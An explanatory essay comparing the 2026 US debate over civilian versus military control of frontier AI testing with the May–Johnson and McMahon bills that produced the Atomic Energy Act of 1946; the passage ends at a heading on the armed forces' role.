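# Civilian or military control of frontier AI oversight, and the precedent of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

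## What civilian and military control mean, and which agencies are involved

Frontier AI models are the most capable artificial intelligence systems that companies have built at a given time. Oversight means that the government tests these models, sets standards and thresholds for them, and acts on the results. Several U.S. agencies have a claim to this work, including civilian ones such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing office in the Commerce Department, and military or intelligence ones such as the National Security Agency (NSA). In 2026 officials and AI companies disagreed over which kind of agency should lead. Congress faced a similar choice over atomic energy in 1946 and gave control to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission.

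The question is who in government should test the models, decide how much capability calls for special handling, and choose what happens next. Many people answer "civilians", but they can mean different things by it.

### Three meanings of civilian control

In its oldest sense, civilian control means that elected leaders command the armed forces. The historian Richard Kohn (1997) defined it as a system in which people who are not career soldiers make, or at least approve, every government decision on war and security, so that security remains subordinate to a nation's larger aims. In the American version, as *The Position of Secretary of Defense* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) describes it, the president is commander-in-chief, while Congress declares war, raises armies and may not fund the army for more than two years at a time. The U.S. Code's section *Secretary of Defense* requires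 the secretary to come from civilian life, and a former regular officer must wait seven years after active duty, or ten after serving as a general or admiral. Congress has waived the wait for some retired generals, including George C. Marshall in 1950 and James Mattis in 2017. The civilian requirement would be weak without a waiting period, because the Department of Justice has read "from civilian life" alone as covering retired officers too.

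Nearly any plan for AI oversight passes this test, since even the general who runs the NSA answers to a civilian secretary and, through him, to the president. People who call for civilian oversight of AI therefore usually want a civilian agency to do the work itself. A civilian agency, in this sense, is a government body outside the security agencies, which are the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the Department of War (the title the Department of Defense has used since September 2025). The distinction depends on who employs the testers, what else the institution exists to do, and how much of its work it keeps secret, rather than on the background of the person who runs it.

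Some people go further and want a body that the president cannot fully direct. The traditional American form is a commission whose members the president may remove only "for cause", which usually means inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission in this way, and it overruled the 1935 case that had allowed it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the president can now probably remove members of dozens of other commissions at will. The Federal Reserve is an exception because the Court upheld its governors' protection the same day, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition".

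Congress still has weaker tools. It can require Senate confirmation, a quorum, or a supermajority vote, so that a commission balanced between the parties could not act without a member from the minority. The drawback, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, is that the agency might act slowly or not at all. The Court treated writing binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing companies as executive power but declined to define the outer limit of that power, so it is unclear how the ruling would apply to a commission that only tested AI models and published its findings. A commission that could block a company from releasing a model would very probably be exercising executive power.

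An arrangement can satisfy one of these meanings and fail another. In October 2026, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, according to Combs (2026) in *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*. He is a civilian who answers to an elected president, so elected leaders are in command. But he also runs an intelligence office, so a security agency has the lead, and he has no independence from the president. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force has members from civilian agencies (the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office) and from the Pentagon (its chief technology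 officer), and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

The law also allows a military officer to lead an office outside the Pentagon. Under the U.S. Code's section *Deputy Directors of National Intelligence*, an active officer may serve as either director or principal deputy director, but officers may not hold both posts at once. An officer who takes either post is no longer supervised by the Secretary of Defense. The NSA, by contrast, would still be part of the Department of War even if it had a civilian director. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence Community (IC)* (2026), the Senate sends an active officer's nomination first to the Armed Services Committee and anyone else's first to the Intelligence Committee.

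### The agencies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. CAISI is a research unit inside NIST that reports directly to the NIST director, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. Companies voluntarily let it test their most capable models before release. Its mandate comes from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who announced it in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Three of its teams deal directly with weapons and hacking: one for chemistry and biology, one for cyber capabilities, and one for the security of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own.

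The office began as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The last change followed a September 2026 order in which Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

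The NSA, part of the Department of War, collects foreign signals intelligence and works on cybersecurity. Its director also oversees the security of classified and military networks and leads US Cyber Command, which directs military operations in cyberspace. In a December 2024 law, included in the notes to the U.S. Code section *Director of the Agency and Director of Compliance*, Congress required the NSA to set up an Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The center works with CAISI on evaluations, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a mid-2026 guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices.

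The Director of National Intelligence leads the intelligence community from an office outside the Department of War. The Secretary of War needs the director's agreement on the choice of a new NSA head. In NSPM-11, a June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, Trump gave the director the lead in setting priorities for intelligence on foreign AI. Under the U.S. Code, the director's duties also include any others the president assigns, which leaves a president a good deal of room to add work on domestic AI.

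The Energy Department is a civilian department with a large military task. It funds 17 national laboratories, including three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. These three have classified facilities and deep knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Horizon considers them a plausible place for classified AI testing. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, named the department as one place where the government could evaluate such weapons risks.

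The Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department, runs export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its AI work has mostly concerned chips and the machines that make them, but in June 2026 the department also used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends most civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure across 16 sectors. According to Horizon, by mid-2026 it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

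The National Cyber Director works in the White House and coordinates cyber policy across agencies. The office has only a few dozen staff, so its influence comes from its closeness to the president. It reportedly drafted much of Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity.

Energy, Treasury, State and Homeland Security are civilian departments, but each contains an intelligence office, so a single department can do both civilian and security work. Knowing which office within a department handles a task is therefore more useful than knowing only the department.

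### Why both kinds of agency have an interest

A model with strong hacking skills can search a program for flaws. The program's maker can use the results to repair it, but an attacker who gets them first can use them to break in. The test of this ability is much the same whoever runs it, but the agencies want the results for different reasons. CISA needs to know which hospital or water utility is exposed and how fast the repairs must go out. A signals-intelligence agency also defends networks, but it spies on foreign ones too and may find an unrepaired flaw useful. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compared early government review of such models to the international export rules for sensors, lasers and avionics, which, like the models, are ordinary products with military uses.

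Knowledge of weapons raises the same difficulty. A model that predicts how proteins behave can help design a drug or a toxin, and CAISI's chemistry and biology team studies biomolecular design for that reason. For nuclear weapons, much of the information a tester would need to grade the model's answers is also classified. CAISI's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, so a serious nuclear test would have to involve the weapons laboratories or another body with cleared staff.

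The security agencies are also customers of the AI industry. In NSPM-11, Trump directed them to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", so an agency that tests a model may belong to a part of government that is eager to use it. The civilian side has its own stake. CAISI's tasks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This is advocacy for the industry, and it fits poorly with testing the industry's products.

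### The functions of oversight

"Oversight" covers several jobs that the government could give to different agencies. The table lists each job and the agency mainly responsible for it under CAISI's mandate, existing law and Trump's order of June 2, 2026 (Executive Order 14409).

| Function | What it involves | Main holder on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measuring what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology | CAISI for unclassified tests; Treasury, the NSA and CISA for a classified cyber benchmark |
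| Standards | Writing guidelines and common methods for security and measurement | NIST and CAISI, on a voluntary basis |
| Setting thresholds | Choosing the level of capability that triggers special handling | The NSA Director, for cyber capabilities |
| Deciding on release | Allowing, delaying or restricting a model's release | The developer |
| Classifying or publishing results | Deciding who may see the findings | The agency that ran the test |
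| Enforcement | Compelling companies, agencies or users to act | CISA, the Attorney General and the Bureau of Industry and Security, each within its own field |

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) separates testing from threshold-setting. Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly develop a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. The process also yields the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA Director makes that determination. NIST has a consulting role in designing the process but is not among the offices that the NSA Director must consult about the determination. The wording leaves the extent of the director's power somewhat unclear. Read strictly, it covers only the threshold, but Horizon takes it to cover the designation of individual models as well.

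Release decisions remain with the companies, and the order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. A developer that joins the order's voluntary framework gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it. According to the Congressional Research Service, such a scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short.

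Classifying an assessment limits who can check it. CAISI has posted assessments of foreign models on its public website, including one of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and outside scientists can criticize the tests it publishes. Under the order, by contrast, officials share the classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and nobody without clearance can judge whether a secret threshold is too high or too low.

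Enforcement is the most scattered of these jobs. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but not to AI developers. The Attorney General can prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. Export controls apply to a model only when foreign access is at stake. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that Clayton's task force has been concentrating on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. Most of that law predates frontier models.

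## The May–Johnson bill and the scientists' revolt, 1945

The U.S. Army ran the project that built the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves took charge of it in September 1942, and his organization, the Manhattan Engineer District, controlled the plants, contracts and secrecy rules. Most of the scientists were civilians, working at sites such as the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Los Alamos in New Mexico. The Army's rules restricted what they could tell each other and the public.

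Officials began planning a permanent replacement for this wartime arrangement before anyone had used the bomb. In May 1945 Secretary of War Henry Stimson created the Interim Committee, a secret group of senior officials and scientists, to advise President Truman on atomic policy. According to the Department of Energy, the committee recommended dropping the bomb on Japan without a warning or a demonstration. The committee was also supposed to propose postwar laws, and it was called "interim" because a permanent body would eventually replace it.

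### The War Department's draft

On July 19, 1945, three days after the first atomic bomb test, the committee discussed a draft law. The members present were Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office; the university presidents James Conant and Karl Compton; and George Harrison, standing in for Stimson. Groves attended by invitation, as did the two men who had written the draft for the War Department, Brigadier General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, a lawyer.

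*Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (Atomic Archive, 1945) shows that the later public dispute began inside the committee. The draft bill created a nine-member commission with four seats for officers, two from the Army and two from the Navy. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians. Royall replied that the subject was mainly military and that Congress would probably act faster if the membership reflected this. Harrison thought the military interest would be protected well enough by an advisory military board and a presidential power to hand the field to the armed forces in war or a threatened emergency. Groves wanted some members with military experience, though not necessarily as representatives of the services.

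Conant also worried about the "sweeping powers" over research. He wanted a measurable limit below which university laboratories could experiment freely, and Compton suggested defining it by the amount of energy released. Bush thought the censorship provisions were too broad and that the law should permit any publication that did not endanger national security. Most of the committee agreed that overly tight rules could make the United States lose its lead. The committee then asked two lieutenants from Groves's organization, both lawyers, to rewrite the draft. Army lawyers therefore decided how to put the civilian scientists' early objections into the text.

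Atomic Archive's short history *The Manhattan Project* says the draft reached Truman through the State Department soon after the fighting ended, and that the affected agencies approved it first. But the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says neither the Bureau of the Budget nor any other department cleared it before it went to Congress. If the museum is right, Truman endorsed a bill that few people outside the War Department had examined for him, which would make his later change of mind less surprising.

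### What the bill contained

Representative Andrew May of Kentucky, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the bill on October 3, 1945. The Congressional Record (1945) has the full text of the Senate version, S. 1463.

The bill proposed an Atomic Energy Commission of nine part-time members, whom the president would appoint with the Senate's consent. They would serve nine-year terms, staggered so that three seats opened every three years. The commission would have to meet only four times a year, and members would receive $50 a day plus expenses and could keep other jobs in business or government. The bill also exempted them from two criminal provisions on conflicts of interest. The Interim Committee had preferred daily pay to salaries because it thought salaried posts would attract political pressure. According to Atomic Archive's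 *The Manhattan Project*, Groves favored part-time service because he thought it would attract more eminent people.

A commission that met four times a year would have left most of the work to its staff. The commission would appoint a full-time administrator, at $15,000 a year, and a deputy, at $12,000, and could dismiss either at will. The administrator would carry out the whole act, subject to the commission's direction. In July Groves had asked that the administrator follow general rules without needing approval for each decision. The bill came close to this, since the administrator would grant permits, though the commission would have to approve the conditions attached to them.

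The bill allowed any active or retired officer to serve as a commissioner, administrator or deputy "without prejudice to his commissioned status". The July draft had reserved four seats for the armed forces. The bill dropped that guarantee but set no maximum, so in principle officers could have filled all nine seats and both full-time jobs. An officer who became administrator would have kept his military pay, with a supplement to bring it up to the civilian salary. Unlike the modern law on the Director of National Intelligence, the bill did not release him from his superiors in the War or Navy Department.

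The president could remove a commissioner only for inability to act, neglect of duty, malfeasance or a conflict of interests, or because keeping the member would be "inimical to the national defense". The last ground is much looser than the others, since it could cover many disagreements about weapons or secrecy. The president could not dismiss the administrator at all. A newly elected president would have inherited both the commission and the official who ran the program. The president's main means of control was a clause requiring the commission to follow the "basic principles" he set on peace, foreign policy and defense.

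Congress would have had limited means of checking the commission. The commission would have had to give Congress an annual report and a financial statement, but could have withheld any part of its property inventory whose disclosure would harm the national interest. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress, could not have disallowed any expense that the commission certified as necessary.

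#### Powers over research

The bill gave the commission "plenary supervision and control" over all sources of atomic energy and all matters connected with research on nuclear fission, the release of atomic energy, and the transmutation of one kind of atom into another. Nobody could process or use uranium, thorium or any heavier element without the administrator's consent. Importing or exporting these materials also required consent, although the Interim Committee had agreed in July that the commission did not need this power. The commission could also requisition or condemn mines, plants, patents and technical information. If it took personal property and the owner rejected its price, it would pay half, and the owner would have to sue for the rest.

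Research needed consent, whatever materials it used, if it would release atomic energy in amounts that the commission considered a national hazard or of military or industrial value. This resembles the limit that Conant had requested, except that the commission would set it after the law had passed and could set it as low as it liked.

The bill did contain promises to scientists. It directed the commission to adopt a policy of "minimum interference with private research", to employ universities and private laboratories as far as possible, and to interfere as little as it could with small experiments in nonprofit laboratories. The commission was also to distribute licenses widely and discourage monopoly. But scientists would have found these statements of policy hard to enforce, while the bill's bans carried criminal penalties.

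#### Secrecy and its penalties

The bill directed the commission to write security regulations on handling, publishing and communicating atomic information. They would cover anything a person had learned, before or after the act, through official duties, through a government contract, license or job, or through work that needed the administrator's consent. The regulations would therefore have reached a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project and gone back to teaching. The bill did not include Bush's proposed rule that people could publish whatever did not endanger national security.

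| Offense | State of mind required | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a security regulation | None | $500 fine, 30 days in prison, or both |
| Breaking a security regulation | Willful, or grossly negligent | $100,000 fine, 10 years in prison, or both |
| Giving atomic information to someone not entitled to it | Intent to jeopardize U.S. interests, or reason to believe that this would result | 30 years in prison, a large fine, or both |
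| Breaking most other parts of the act | Willful | $100,000 fine, 10 years in prison, or both |

The penalty in the first row is unusual because it applied even to honest mistakes. Any breach of the regulations was also grounds for dismissal, even without a conviction. The administrator could order dismissals at other government agencies and at contractors and license holders, so a university with an atomic contract might have had to fire a professor if the administrator ordered it.

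### The committee dispute and the House hearings

In a message on October 3, Truman asked Congress for a commission with roughly these powers. He conceded that the measures might seem "drastic and far-reaching" but argued that the discovery involved "forces of nature too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts". He also announced talks on international control, first with Britain and Canada and then with other countries.

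When Johnson introduced the bill that day, he asked the Senate to refer it to its Committee on Military Affairs. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican from Michigan, objected. In early September he had proposed a joint committee of six senators and six representatives to study the whole subject (Evening Post, *Use of Atomic Energy*, 1945). The Senate had approved the idea the week before, but the House had not acted.

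Vandenberg argued that atomic energy was "infinitely more than a military question" and too large for any standing committee. Atomic bills were already scattered among several of them. He also had little respect for the Military Affairs Committee's work so far. It had approved an earlier bill that would have put the Chief Justice in charge of an atomic commission, and the Chief Justice had promptly said he could not serve. Alben Barkley, the Democratic majority leader, answered that the War Department had developed atomic energy for military purposes, and that the bill dealt only with its domestic control. Carl Hatch of New Mexico sided with Vandenberg, saying that sending the bill to Military Affairs would amount to the Senate recognizing atomic energy as a force only for war.

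The senators left the bill on the table that day without choosing a committee. The dispute was partly about jurisdiction, but it also affected the substance of the legislation. The Military Affairs Committee worked regularly with the War Department, and Johnson, the bill's sponsor, expected the bill to go there. A new committee would have no such relationship and could start from a different draft.

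May's own House committee held a hearing on the bill on October 9 and expected one day to be enough. Groves, Bush and Conant supported the bill in the House hearings, according to Atomic Archive. They testified that the commission needed its sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy. Bush and Conant supported the bill even though it did not follow Bush's rule on publication and still allowed officers to serve. They may have preferred an imperfect law soon to a long delay, or thought the clauses on universities had given them enough.

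Scientists protested that the hearing was too short, and the committee held a second day on October 18. The House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy* (1945), the printed record of both days, is 141 pages long. Two days was little scrutiny for a bill that covered a whole field of science and allowed prison terms of up to 30 years.

### The scientists organize

The scientists had begun to organize before they saw the bill. Those at Los Alamos founded an association on August 30, 1945, two weeks after Japan announced its surrender. They believed that their special knowledge gave them political and social responsibilities beyond those of other citizens. Scientists at the other sites also formed groups.

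The scientists' main concern was international control. *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965), a history of their movement, describes their three messages to the public: the United States could not keep a monopoly on the bomb, no effective defense against it existed, and a nuclear arms race would probably destroy civilization. The May–Johnson bill dealt with a narrower, domestic question, but it directly threatened their work, and Congress seemed about to pass it within weeks.

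Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed the May–Johnson bill. Time reported that they most disliked its emphasis on secrecy. They thought this reflected an Army view of the atom as primarily a weapon, while they saw a new field of knowledge that should benefit everyone. According to Time's *The Atomic Age*, some also thought nationalizing atomic research would be a fatal error, and a few talked of deliberately breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Under the bill, a willful breach of the commission's security rules could have meant ten years in prison.

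The National WWII Museum's list of opponents includes Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s, the physicist Edward Condon, and Harold Urey, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering heavy hydrogen. Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who all sat on the scientific panel that advised the Interim Committee, found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. The scientists therefore divided more by whether they had advised the government in private than by how famous they were. The advisers knew, or thought they knew, how officials intended to use the bill's powers. The others first saw the bill as a finished text and could judge it only by its wording, which allowed a great deal.

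That autumn the local groups joined in the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which became the Federation of American Scientists in January 1946. The scientists wrote to members of Congress, visited their offices and talked to the press. They had an advantage over most lobbyists because few legislators could judge for themselves what atomic secrecy protected or what harm it would do.

The protests led even May's committee to begin overhauling the bill. Late in 1945 it reported a revised version, H.R. 4566. The House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945) included additional minority views. Even the committee chaired by the bill's sponsor was therefore not united behind it, and the bill never became law.

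### Truman withdraws his support

Truman withdrew his support in late 1945, as the bill lost backing. This was easier because his message had outlined the legislation he wanted, so he could reject the War Department's version and still say he wanted a commission with strong powers.

The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an online reference, explains that Congress and eventually Truman rejected the May–Johnson bill because it gave the military too much power over the future of nuclear technology. It credits the scientists with pushing this argument, citing Smith and the official history by Hewlett and Anderson, *The New World* (1962). Richard Hewlett was the chief historian of the Atomic Energy Commission and could use its classified files, but by his own account its officials could change what he wrote. The commission also owed its existence to the bill's defeat. Its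 official history is indispensable for what happened inside the government, but it is not neutral about whether the bill deserved to lose.

Neither Johnson nor Vandenberg won the dispute over committees. Vandenberg's joint committee failed, and Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to create its own Special Committee on Atomic Energy. He became its chairman on October 22. McMahon, a lawyer, had introduced a bill in September for federal control that would have banned private exploitation of atomic energy. His committee heard witnesses until December 20, when he introduced S. 1717 as a substitute for the May–Johnson bill. S. 1717 eventually became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

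In a February 1946 letter to McMahon about S. 1717, Truman praised the new committee's "thorough and impartial" hearings and described his October message as a call for a policy on domestic control (Truman, 1946). In October he had wanted Congress to act as promptly as possible.

### Whether the bill meant military control

The War Department had a reasonable case. It wanted to avoid a gap between the Army's control and whatever came next, and the bill would have transferred the Manhattan District's plants, ore, patents, contracts, records and unspent money all at once. Officers knew the program better than almost anyone else, so barring them from serving would have deprived the commission of experience. There was also a serious argument for secrecy, because the United States was then the only country with the bomb, and its officials did not want to reveal how to make one before other governments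 had agreed to controls.

The bill's text is good evidence that the department was not trying to keep atomic energy for itself. The bill took the Manhattan District's property away from the Army and barred every other government agency from atomic research and development without the administrator's consent. The armed forces were exempt only for military purposes, in time of war or national emergency, and at the president's direction. In normal peacetime, the Army would therefore have needed the new commission's permission to work on atomic bombs.

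The exemption was wider than it looks, though, because the national emergency that Franklin Roosevelt had proclaimed in 1941 was still legally in force in October 1945, after the fighting had stopped. Truman could have used it on the day he signed the act.

The critics' best evidence was that the bill combined part-time commissioners with a full-time administrator who could be a serving officer. The commission could have appointed Groves, which would have left most of the important decisions with the man who had made them during the war, supervised by nine people who had other jobs and met once a quarter. The department's supporters could answer that a president and Senate who disliked this could choose commissioners who would appoint someone else. That is true, but it depends on the good judgment of whoever holds office, and the bill made mistakes hard to correct by limiting the president's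 power to remove commissioners.

On balance, the bill permitted military control but did not require it. It would formally have created a civilian agency outside the War Department, with members appointed by a civilian president. Opponents who called it an Army takeover overstated its terms. Their complaints about research and secrecy were better founded, because those provisions would have been just as severe with civilians in all eleven posts. "Military control" was probably the more effective slogan, since voters could grasp it more easily than a rule on criminal intent.

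The department could have removed much of the slogan's force by barring serving officers from the commission and its two top jobs. Bush and Conant had asked for an all-civilian commission in July. Royall had resisted because he expected military members to speed the bill through Congress, but the possibility that officers would serve became one of the main reasons it failed.

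## The McMahon bill and the compromise that became law, 1946

Senator McMahon had chaired the Senate's Special Committee on Atomic Energy for two months when he introduced S. 1717 on December 20, 1945. The record of the committee's November 28 hearing lists Edward Condon, the physicist who had opposed the May–Johnson bill, as scientific adviser and James Newman, a lawyer, as special assistant. Newman drafted the bill with Byron Miller, another government lawyer, whose notes and drafts survive in the *Byron S. Miller papers*.

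McMahon could not count on his own committee to support his bill. According to the American Institute of Physics, its eleven members included Edwin Johnson, who had sponsored the War Department's bill in the Senate, and Thomas Hart, a retired admiral. Vandenberg was also a member.

### The first draft

S. 1717 proposed a commission of five full-time members, where the May–Johnson bill had proposed nine part-time ones. Since 1870 federal law had generally kept serving officers out of civil posts. The War Department had written a waiver of that rule into May–Johnson, but Newman and Miller left it out of S. 1717. Under their draft the commission would also hold the finished bombs, and the armed forces would have no committee of their own to oversee its work.

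The section on secrecy was titled "Dissemination of Information". According to the American Physical Society, it included language in favor of spreading scientific and technical knowledge about atomic energy, which gave scientists the reassurance they had been looking for.

Groves opposed the draft because he thought that its security provisions were weak, that it gave the military too small a presence, and that commissioners should not serve full time. He also wanted the armed forces to keep custody of the bombs, as Atomic Archive recounts. Custody was probably his most practical objection, because in a sudden war the armed forces would have to collect their most powerful weapon from another agency before they could use it. But a separate custodian makes it harder for a commander to use a bomb without the president's order, and supporters of civilian custody accepted some delay for that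 reason.

McMahon's committee began hearings on the bill on January 22, 1946, and was still hearing witnesses on April 8, according to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy's *Atomic energy act of 1946* (1946). By then the printed record ran to 539 pages, nearly four times the length of the House record on the May–Johnson bill.

### Truman's letter

Truman supported McMahon in a letter of February 1, which he released the next day. He wrote that the commission "should be composed exclusively of civilians" (Truman Library, 1946), but added that this should not disqualify former military personnel. He would have preferred three members, because he thought larger groups unwieldy, and considered it essential that they work full-time.

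Most of the letter dealt with ownership of materials, patents and research. Truman wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of fissionable materials, such as plutonium and uranium-235, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He conceded that a monopoly had disadvantages but thought them small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own these materials. He still wanted private companies to be able to develop devices that used atomic energy, so he proposed compulsory licensing of patents, with regulated royalties. He also wanted the law to protect independent research and keep controls on information from stifling science.

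Four months earlier, Truman had asked Congress to pass a bill that would have let military officers fill every seat on the commission. He said he had changed his position because he had since received more technical information and seen the public opinion expressed at the hearings. In the letter, he ruled out serving officers as commissioners but did not say how the armed forces should make their views known to the commission.

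### The Canadian spy case

Two weeks later the debate turned toward secrecy. On February 16 news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected, and 22 people were then arrested. McMahon called a closed session with Groves, Secretary of State James Byrnes and J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had given Soviet agents information about the Manhattan Project.

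A Washington columnist had reported that the Russians were after atomic secrets. Groves may have been the columnist's source, according to the *Notes for Chapter Nine* of Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. If this suspicion is right, the bill's best-known military opponent helped cause the alarm that changed it.

The news strengthened the position of senators who already favored secrecy. TIME's *THE CONGRESS* reported that they had agreed the United States should keep the secret of the bomb, even though scientists insisted there was no secret to keep. The committee rewrote the section on information and changed its title from "Dissemination" to "Control". Some scientists tried to avoid suspicion. Willie Higinbotham, who ran the Washington office of the Federation of American Scientists, met FBI agents every week in a coffee shop and briefed them on an allied advocacy group.

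The spy case showed the need for a better law against espionage, but it was a poor reason to prefer military control, because Nunn May had passed on his information while the Army was running the American program under its own secrecy rules. Senators were deciding on secrecy and military influence in the same bill, in the same weeks, however, and the case made it harder to argue for less of either.

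### The Vandenberg amendment

In March Vandenberg proposed an amendment that kept the commission under civilian control but required it to consult a new body of military representatives. He was an unlikely advocate for the War Department, because he had told the Senate in October that atomic energy was far more than a military question.

By the usual account, the first version let this body take up any matter it thought relevant to the "common defense and security". That phrase is very broad. The finished Act uses it to describe the law's "paramount objective", and again in the rules on who may receive fissionable material, who may hold a license and what scientists may publish. Military representatives with this power could have intervened in a decision about a hospital's supply of radioactive material or a university's research contract.

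Reporters asked Truman about the proposal on March 14. He said the military had an important part to play and the commission should consult it, but it was a mistake to think "only the military can guard the national security". He wanted full responsibility to rest with a civilian group directly under the president, who was already commander-in-chief. When a reporter said the amendment seemed to meet this test, Truman replied that he had not read it (Truman Library, 1946).

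The committee then narrowed the wording. In the revised version, which became law, the military body could take up matters that it judged "to relate to military applications". Examples in the text include developing, making, using and storing bombs, allocating fissionable material for military research, and controlling information about atomic weapons. The wording no longer covered civilian medicine, power or basic science, at least on an ordinary reading.

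The revision's weakness was that the military representatives would decide what counted as a military application. Much of the commission's work could qualify, since the same plants made material for bombs and for research. Still, the new wording gave the commission and the president a standard for resisting a stretched claim. Under the earlier wording, they would have had to argue that something had no bearing on the nation's security, which would have been much harder.

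### The votes in Congress

McMahon submitted his committee's 125-page report, *Atomic energy act of 1946* (McMahon, 1946), on April 19. By then the bill also provided for a joint committee of Congress to oversee atomic energy.

The Senate passed the McMahon bill on June 1 by unanimous consent, in a voice vote. *ATOMIC POWER*, from the N.Z. Press Association, reported that both parties sponsored it. Vandenberg called the bill "a formula against world devastation". According to *Time*, the debate took little more than two hours, and senators made only two minor amendments. This speed is understandable because the senators most likely to object had sat on McMahon's committee and spent months changing the text.

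The bill met more resistance in the House, where it went to the Military Affairs Committee under Andrew May, whose own atomic bill had failed. The House Military Affairs Committee (1946) issued its report on July 10, with minority views attached. On the floor, opponents argued that the bill would give away the secret of the bomb. Helen Gahagan Douglas of California, who sponsored it in the House, answered that the American lead in weapons could only be temporary, but that the bill could help the country keep its lead in science.

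The House passed the bill on July 20 by 265 votes to 79, but its version put one military representative on the commission. A conference committee of senators and representatives then had to reconcile the House and Senate versions. The senators, led by Vandenberg, refused to accept a military commissioner, and the House gave way, according to Time. The committee also removed most of the House's other substantive amendments. Both houses approved the committee's version on July 26, and Truman signed it on August 1.

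The armed forces probably gained more from Vandenberg's liaison committee than they would have from the seat the House wanted for an officer on the five-member commission. One officer could not have outvoted the civilians, and he would have had no statutory right to take a lost vote to the president. He would, however, have voted on everything, including research grants and the release of scientific papers, whereas the committee had a say only on military applications. A serving officer would also have had superiors in the War or Navy Department, so it would have been unclear whether he was voting for himself or for them.

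The conference also argued over patents. Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado spoke for 90 minutes in favor of the Senate's section, which banned patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material. *A Law Is Passed* (Miller, 1948), a history of the Act by its drafter, describes Millikin as having studied the House's objections carefully and concluded that only the Senate's section could both protect secrecy and serve the public, which had paid for the whole field. *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, an Atomic Insights blog post that quotes Miller's account, describes the speech as an attempt to hold back a competing fuel. Miller was defending his own work, and the blog post infers Millikin's motive from his oil shale investment, so neither settles why he spoke. His stated reasons match those in Truman's February letter.

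### The Act's institutions

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created an Atomic Energy Commission of five members, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. They could hold no other job. Ordinary members received $15,000 a year and the chairman $17,500, and three members made a quorum. The president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, not on the loose "national defense" ground in the May–Johnson bill. Members would eventually serve staggered five-year terms, but the first commissioners' terms would all expire on August 1, 1948, giving the president and Senate an early chance to replace the whole commission.

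The Act does not explicitly require commissioners to be civilians. Serving officers were excluded by an older law about civil posts, which Congress waived for a single position, and by the ban on outside employment. Retired officers could serve, as Truman had wanted.

A general manager would run the agency from day to day. Unlike the administrator in the May–Johnson bill, he would be appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. The commission would decide which of its functions he carried out, and its full-time commissioners could supervise him closely.

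The Act created a General Advisory Committee of nine people "appointed from civilian life" to give scientific advice on materials, production and research. They would meet at least four times a year and be paid $50 for each day's work. The War Department had proposed almost exactly these terms for the commissioners themselves. Congress kept the idea of eminent part-time members but put them on a committee that could only advise.

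#### The role of the armed forces

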